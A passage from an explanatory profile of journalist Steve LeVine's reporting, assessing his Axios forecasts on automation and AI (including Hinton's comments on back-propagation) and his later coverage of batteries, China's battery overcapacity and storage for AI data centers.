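On September 17, 2018, LeVine led the newsletter with a World Economic Forum forecast that machines' share of the work at large companies in 20 economies would rise from 29% to 42% by 2022 and 52% by 2025 (Axios, 2018). These were shares of working hours, according to the Star Tribune's *Machines to handle over half workplace tasks by 2025* (2018). The figures came from a study of executives and specialists in 12 industries, as Fortune's *The Robot Takeover Is Coming* (2018) noted, so they reflected what companies expected to do.

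The World Economic Forum's *Machines will do more tasks than humans by 2025* (2018) forecast 133 million new jobs and 75 million displaced by 2022, which the Forum presented as good news for jobs overall. LeVine was more interested in the condition attached to the forecast. Saadia Zahidi, the lead author, told him that the operative word was "if", because the new jobs would not emerge unless people learned the skills for them. Retraining would take 101 days on average, and two-thirds of the companies in the report intended to retrain only their most skilled employees.

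In the World Economic Forum's 2023 report, which still divided work between people and machines, employers estimated that machines did 34% of it, well short of the 42% predicted for 2022. The Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* surveyed more than 1,000 employers in 55 economies and sorted tasks into three groups instead of two. People mainly did 47% of tasks, technology mainly did 22%, and the two together did 30%, according to the summary *WEF Future of Jobs Report 2025 Highlights*.

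The change of method makes the comparison rough, but the prediction was still too high. Counting half of the shared tasks as machine work puts the machines' share at 37%, and it reaches 52% only if all of them are counted. The employers expected technology alone to do 34% of tasks by 2030. They answered before AI agents came into wide use, so the share in 2026 may well be higher.

In the same September article, LeVine recalled a forecast from an earlier newsletter item that AI would make a difference only slowly until the late 2020s and rapidly after that. He took the Forum's figures as a sign that automation was moving faster than forecast. The earlier forecast has proved more accurate.

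### Geoffrey Hinton and back-propagation

In September 2017 LeVine spoke to Geoffrey Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and a researcher at Google, on the sidelines of a conference in Toronto. Hinton had co-written a 1986 paper on back-propagation, the method that trains a neural network by passing its errors backward and adjusting its connections. He told LeVine he was now "deeply suspicious" of the method. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said in the article, which Slashdot reposted as *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017).

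A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training means finding weights that produce the right answers. One way is to change a single weight slightly, check whether the answers improve, and move on to the next. Back-propagation computes the effect of every weight at once. Hinton explained to Ford in *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews, that this makes it a billion times faster for a network with a billion weights.

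Suppose a chain has an input of 1 and two weights, 2 and 3. The output is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, but the right answer is 10, so the error is 4. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by twice that increase, because the signal reaching that weight is 2. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by three times that increase, because the second weight then triples it. Back-propagation multiplies the error by each weight's effect on the output and changes the weight by a small fraction of the result, here one hundredth. The second weight goes up by 0.01 × 4 × 2 = 0.08 and the first by 0.01 × 4 × 3 = 0.12. The new output is 2.12 × 3.08, or about 6.53, and the procedure starts again.

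LeVine's explanation of neural networks, which Briggs quotes in *What Neural Nets Really Are*, was slightly inaccurate. LeVine described the weights as labels that represent a photo or a voice, but the activity of the units represents the photo, and the weights hold what the network has learned from all its examples.

Hinton soon objected to the article, telling Ford that the context "wasn't properly reported". According to Hinton, he had been discussing the brain, which may not use back-propagation, and had said that whatever the brain does use would be worth trying in machines. He added that giving up back-propagation "would be crazy". His explanation is only partly convincing, because LeVine quoted him on how artificial networks might learn on their own, without labeled examples: "I suspect that means getting rid of back-propagation." LeVine also reported that other scientists at the conference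 still saw a core role for the method. His summary near the top of the article, that Hinton wanted the breakthrough "dispensed with", was a fair reading of Hinton's quoted remarks, but evidently not what Hinton meant.

Back-propagation still trains the leading models. Large language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which needs no human labels, so the method has achieved much of what Hinton had doubted it could. In 2023, according to MIT Sloan, Hinton said he had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain but now considered AI a relatively imminent "existential threat". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he has since put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% to 20%.

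### The skeptics about AI

Other doubters thought the technology itself was overrated. Rodney Brooks, a founder of modern robotics and co-inventor of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, said in Axios' *Robots overhyped, overfeared* that AI was "not inherently powerful" and might not be for hundreds of years. He expected the press to ask within three to five years what had happened to all the promises. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Brooks was more accurate in predicting that cars would drive themselves only in certain lanes at certain times, as driverless taxis still keep to approved areas.

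Waddell described a sharper version of the dispute in the November 27 issue of Axios (2018). The technologist Ray Kurzweil expected machines as intelligent as humans by 2029. Brooks called that "nonsense" and predicted that machines would be about as smart as a mouse by then, with humanlike intelligence arriving perhaps by 2200. His comparison with a mouse has not held up, since AI models now write software and prove new theorems. Waddell also wrote "AI hubris", the lead item in Axios (2019) the day before LeVine left. In it, Gary Marcus of New York University argued that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, lacked common sense, and that without it machines would never comprehend a passage of fiction. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI replied that the data so far supported "continuing success", and progress over the next seven years bore him out.

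### The last issue

LeVine wrote his final issue on August 23, 2019, before moving to Medium, and left the newsletter to Waddell and Pandey. "We end where we began," he told readers (Axios, 2019), but he no longer asked whether this time was different. He wrote that there was no "future of work", only a painful transition that had begun four decades earlier and could last for decades more. He said robots were so far "destroying many more jobs than they are creating", but that this was not inevitable because people could decide what to use the machines for.

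Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who later shared a Nobel prize, told LeVine that it was "a matter of choice" how much to invest in replacing workers and how much in helping them work better. People who argued over whether robots would destroy or create more jobs overlooked that choice. Firms, governments and ordinary people had shaped the outcome before. LeVine compared it with globalization, which governments could have managed in a way that protected living standards in the American towns it hurt.

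LeVine gave no figure for the jobs destroyed, and in the same essay he described unemployment near a half-century low. Automation could have destroyed jobs even so. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had estimated that each additional industrial robot per thousand workers lowers the employed share of the US population by about 0.2 percentage points. That comes to a few hundred thousand jobs, a loss that can ruin a factory town yet be hard to see in national figures when the economy is growing. The estimate covers only industrial robots, so it can't be applied to automation in general.

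The essay gives less detail on how anyone would make the choice. A company that can save money by replacing its cashiers has little reason not to, and LeVine proposed no tax or subsidy to change that. He relayed a suggestion from Benjamin Pring, of the outsourcing company Cognizant, that governments decide whether to require a middle-class wage, and he advised parents to get their children some digital training.

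Economists were still arguing over the same choice seven years later. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had appeared in the newsletter in July 2019, when its founder, Robert Atkinson, told Waddell that the country needed to automate "faster and better". ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) objects to a paper that distinguishes technologies that help workers or create new tasks from those that automate their jobs. It calls the paper's authors "AI Luddites" and describes their emphasis on automation as the main cause of workers' troubles as incorrect or exaggerated. The slow pace of occupational change that Summers and his colleagues measured supports ITIF's view of the past, but the payroll records of young software developers are a reason to doubt that the past is a safe guide.

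LeVine wrote almost nothing at Axios about AI safety, loss of control or AI weapons. Waddell (2019) covered autonomous weapons in *Avoiding the AI weapons race*. The newsletter's last issue did recommend *End Times*, a book on existential risks by Bryan Walsh, a former editor at Time. LeVine called such disasters improbable but "not invention", and gave a giant volcano and an asteroid as examples.

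## Medium and The Electric, 2019 to 2026

After leaving Axios in August 2019, LeVine became editor at large at Medium, an online publishing platform that also ran its own magazines. Talking Biz News reported that he would write for three of them about technology, economics and demographics, and how these affect society and politics. In the second half of September he published three long articles in Marker, Medium's business magazine, on subjects including Uber, WeWork and Tesla. When he appeared on The Jim Rutt Show in early 2020, his latest article was "The Geopolitics of Aliens".

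On September 24, 2019, LeVine returned to batteries with *Tesla May Have Invented a Million-Mile Electric Car Battery*. The article examined Elon Musk's promise, made that April, that by the end of 2020 Tesla would have a battery that lasted a million miles and a million driverless taxis on the road. The average American would need 76 years to drive a million miles, so the battery made little sense for a private car, but a taxi that runs day and night could use it.

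LeVine took the battery more seriously than the taxis because it came from Jeff Dahn, who had left 3M to work for Tesla and had just published the test results with 13 co-authors. Ordinary cathode particles are clusters of small crystals, which tend to crack as the battery charges and discharges. Dahn's team used larger single crystals, which crack much less, and added chemicals to the electrolyte so that the battery could charge quickly without damage. One researcher told LeVine that such cells might cost 15 to 20% more than existing ones. LeVine found it "hard to see" how Tesla could get the battery from a published paper into customers' cars within a year, and he was right. Tesla's robotaxi service didn't open until June 2025, when it started in Austin with a small fleet.

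In the same article he cited a forecast by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, that the price of battery packs would fall from $176 per kilowatt-hour in 2018 to under $100 within five years. He admitted that $100 had once seemed "all but absurd". The forecast was nearly right. In 2024 the average pack cost about $115 per kilowatt-hour, and packs for fully electric cars cost slightly less than $100.

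In November 2020 LeVine started The Mobilist, a Medium blog about batteries and electric cars that he planned to publish every Tuesday and Friday. The opening post, *This Time, We Really Do Seem to Be Moving*, began with Thomas Edison, who in 1883 saw no hope of a workable commercial battery. LeVine thought 137 years of tinkering were proving Edison wrong, but he called consumer demand the "largest remaining question" because only small groups of early buyers had taken to electric cars.

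He was right to leave that question open. By 2025, about half of new cars sold in China were plug-in models, compared with roughly a tenth in the United States. On November 20 of that year, he published "Look for Gasoline Cars to be Crowding Roads for Decades Longer" in The Information.

### The Electric and its widening subject

LeVine left Medium in 2021 to start *The Electric* at The Information. Talking Biz News described it as a stand-alone premium subscription publication. The second issue came out in July, and in September he was still calling the newsletter a "paid beta". That year he wrote a long piece every Sunday, added short "flash analyses" during the week and interviewed guests in live chats. *The Electric* now appears every Monday and Thursday, for subscribers only. Its title still included his name in mid-October 2026, so he was still in the job.

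Most of the early issues were about electric cars and what goes into them, though in September 2021 LeVine argued that Musk should refund $2.3 billion to buyers of Tesla's driver-assistance software. By mid-2025 he was writing as often about other machines. Within a few weeks that summer, The Information published his issues on batteries for humanoid robots, Toyota's $1 billion bet on the air taxi company Joby, and five former Waymo executives who were building self-driving excavators. In February 2026 he wrote about ADA Space, a Chinese startup that plans to put a data center in orbit, spread across 2,800 satellites.

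On July 7, 2025, LeVine explained that batteries connect these subjects. President Donald Trump disliked electric vehicles but wanted the government to spend on drones, humanoid robots, AI data centers and electric aircraft, all of which also need batteries. LeVine argued that it was hard to have one industry without the other.

### The forecasts of 2021

The second issue is the best test of LeVine's judgment because he set out three possible futures for batteries in it. Batteries might use silicon anodes, which startups such as Sila and Enovix were developing, or lithium metal anodes, which store even more energy but were further from production. Or carmakers might stay with improved versions of ordinary batteries, above all lithium iron phosphate (LFP). In that case, he wrote in The Information, the Chinese companies CATL and BYD would probably win, and investors would lose most of the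 billions they had put into new designs.

LeVine had good evidence for taking LFP seriously. CATL was making it for $80 per kilowatt-hour, and BYD was advertising a range of 433 miles for its version. A dozen of the main patents were due to expire that September, and LeVine expected a rush to build LFP factories outside China. But when he called around, he found only one Western or South Korean company planning one. That was Lithium Australia, which was trying to raise $115 million for a plant that could supply about 90,000 cars a year.

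By 2024, lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries made up nearly half of the world's electric car batteries, and the Chinese companies CATL and BYD led the market. LeVine reported in June 2025 that the West's first commercial-scale LFP production had begun only the month before, at a South Korean company's plant in Michigan. The LFP patents had expired almost four years earlier.

His visits to the startups left him a little more hopeful than he should have been. He came away with the impression that Sila and Enovix would both bring their technology to market and help rebuild American manufacturing. Sila's anode did reach customers that September, in a fitness band made by Whoop, but its first car-scale factory opened only in 2025, at the late end of its target of supplying BMW and Daimler by 2024 or 2025. Enovix put its main factory in Malaysia. In August 2022 a stock analyst set a price target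 of $100 for Enovix shares, then trading around $20. Four years later The Electric summed up the company's position in a headline, The Information's *Enovix Next-Gen Batteries Are Terrific. Are They Also Obsolete?*

On October 31, 2021, LeVine correctly forecast that companies were on track to build far more battery factories than the electric car industry would need this decade, and compared the boom to the railroads of the nineteenth century. He was less accurate in warning the same day that a shortage of battery metals could prevent up to 35 million electric car sales. Lithium prices soared until late 2022, but then fell by more than 80% in little over a year because supply had grown faster than demand.

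### Machine learning for battery design

LeVine first wrote about AI in The Electric as a laboratory tool. On October 26, 2021, in The Information's *AI Can Make Better EV Batteries*, he asked why machine learning had changed drug discovery but had little effect on batteries. Drawing on two new research papers, he blamed a lack of data. Battery scientists had run tens of thousands of experiments over four decades without methodically storing and labeling the results, and many kept even harmless results secret for fear of helping a rival. Training a model requires data from failed experiments as well as successful ones.

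The next day, at an event The Information billed as "Will AI Transform Batteries?", he put the question to Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who ran Landing AI, and Tim Holme, the chief technology officer of the lithium-metal battery startup QuantumScape.

In March 2022 LeVine described an attempt to work with little data. Cuberg, a California startup developing a lithium-metal battery, was spending too long testing electrolytes. It hired Aionics, a Stanford University spinoff, and in about a year the two companies built a model that could pick promising electrolytes out of thousands. Aionics (2022) reposted a passage in which its founder, Austin Sendek, told LeVine that cutting the number of electrolytes to test from 100 to 20 would be "a total win".

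Cuberg's chief executive had wanted the model to find the one electrolyte that would make the battery work, but it still couldn't. In The Information's *Why EV Battery Makers Need to Start Using Machine Learning*, LeVine nevertheless called such efforts necessary if Western companies were to have any chance against Tesla and China.

In a later edition he reported that the startups selling these tools weren't earning much. OpenAI and companies like it were taking in billions of dollars, he wrote in The Information, but the small industry using AI to design batteries was "not sharing in the largesse".

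Sendek argued convincingly in Latitude Media's *How to monetize AI in the battery sector* that customers can't easily put a price on faster research, because years of further work separate a better electrolyte from a profitable battery. For one customer, Cuberg, a good model shortened the search for an electrolyte but couldn't keep the company in business. The Swedish battery maker Northvolt bought Cuberg, then ran into financial trouble, and in late 2024 another startup, Lyten, acquired the California operation's assets, including $25 million of equipment.

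### China's idle factories

In 2015 LeVine bet on the United States to win the battery race. By 2022 he was posting on The Information's forum about "Why China looks likely to keep dominating batteries", and much of his later reporting covers what happened after China won.

A Chinese company's purchase of an Argentine lithium producer for about a billion dollars prompted that post, in which he asked whether any Western company apart from Tesla was showing the same commercial drive.

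LeVine reported in The Information that Chinese manufacturers had built so many battery plants that more than 40% of the country's plants stood idle by January 2026. Idle plants push prices down because owners owe the same rent and loan payments whether or not their plants are running, so they will take almost any order that pays slightly more than the cost of materials and labor. When many owners do this at once, prices can fall below what a plant needs to survive in the long run.

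The Chinese government tried to stop the price war. In November 2025 a senior official told a dozen of the largest battery companies to scale back their "irrational" competition, and in January 2026 the government ended tax subsidies on battery exports. LeVine expected the changes to make the biggest companies even bigger. That is plausible, because a company the size of CATL can absorb a lost subsidy more easily than a small rival with thin margins.

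### Startups turn to China and to the military

The low prices hurt American startups, but the startups could also use the idle Chinese plants for manufacturing. On December 1, 2025, LeVine gave the example of Sepion Technologies, which had raised $18.7 million in 2021, enough for a pilot production line and sample cells. Startups like it had failed to win big sales in the West and were now going to China. By late January he was describing the empty Chinese factories as a prime opportunity for these startups.

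Other startups found military customers. On December 29, 2025, LeVine wrote in The Information that companies with new kinds of batteries had rebranded themselves as defense manufacturers and were "finally earning revenue". Drone makers will pay extra for lighter batteries, which keep drones in the air longer, and they need far fewer cells than carmakers do. LeVine had feared a similar outcome in July 2021, when he warned that the new designs might end up competing for niche markets such as drones and battery-powered planes.

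A company cannot easily follow both strategies. From October 2027, US law will bar the Pentagon from buying batteries made by six Chinese companies, including CATL and BYD, so a startup that has its cells made in one of their plants may lose its military customers.

Jain, Maheshwari and Campagnol found in *Battery Boom or Battery Bust* that Western investment in new battery chemistries had fallen sharply in the years before 2026. But by early November 2026, many investors were leaving AI and pouring cash into startups developing batteries and the machines that use them, according to The Information's *Amid the AI Pullback, Investors Pile Into Battery Industry Deals*.

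### Batteries for AI data centers

A data center needs batteries because its servers can fail if the power drops out for even a fraction of a second. Batteries carry the load until the backup generators start. During AI training, thousands of chips calculate at once and then pause together to exchange results, so power demand can also jump and fall by many megawatts within seconds. A battery that discharges during the jumps and recharges during the pauses keeps demand on the grid steady. Canary Media's *A new class of batteries helps data centers play nicely* describes a system from the startup ON.Energy that is meant to protect the data center from surges on the grid and the grid from disruptions at the data center.

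Batteries can also help a data center open sooner. If it needs 100 megawatts but the local utility can spare only 80 on the hottest afternoons, a battery that supplies 20 megawatts for four hours, or 80 megawatt-hours, fills the gap without the wait for new power lines. Latitude Media's *The battery boom behind the AI buildout* (2026) attributes the industry's enthusiasm to power quality, lower costs and this kind of flexibility. Cheap LFP cells suit the job well because weight hardly matters in a battery that never moves.

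The batteries can be very large. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* counted 720 Tesla Megapacks in a July satellite image of the site. If each holds 3.9 megawatt-hours, as recent models do, the total is about 2,800 megawatt-hours, or 35 times the capacity of the battery in the example above.

On December 11, 2025, LeVine reported that the price of stationary storage batteries had fallen by 45% that year, which he attributed to the Chinese price war. BloombergNEF's annual survey found the same drop, to about $70 per kilowatt-hour. The lower price helped companies building data centers but made it harder to sell them American batteries.

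In October, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, was predicting that a new electric pickup would wow customers. By December 22, when LeVine wrote about the company, Ford had canceled its electric F-150 and planned to supply batteries to data centers. In his headline, LeVine said the move reflected "an industry adrift". That may be too harsh, since Ford had more battery-making capacity than its electric cars needed, and demand for storage was growing. But prices in the storage market had just fallen by almost half.

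Demand from data centers was not enough to save Natron Energy, which made an unusual sodium-based battery that delivers quick bursts of power to AI chips. The company had looked like a rare winner among American battery makers, but on June 30, 2025, LeVine reported in The Information, citing people familiar with the situation, that it was "pretty much out of cash". Natron shut down that September.

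Peak Energy, a Colorado startup, kept working on sodium batteries for the grid, though skeptics told LeVine that October that the batteries were too expensive to beat Chinese products. A year later, General Motors was backing the company. In *At Peak Energy, the Focus is on Avoiding the Missteps*, published by The Information in October 2026, Peak said it was on its way to undercutting China's dominance of the large batteries that serve data centers and the grid.
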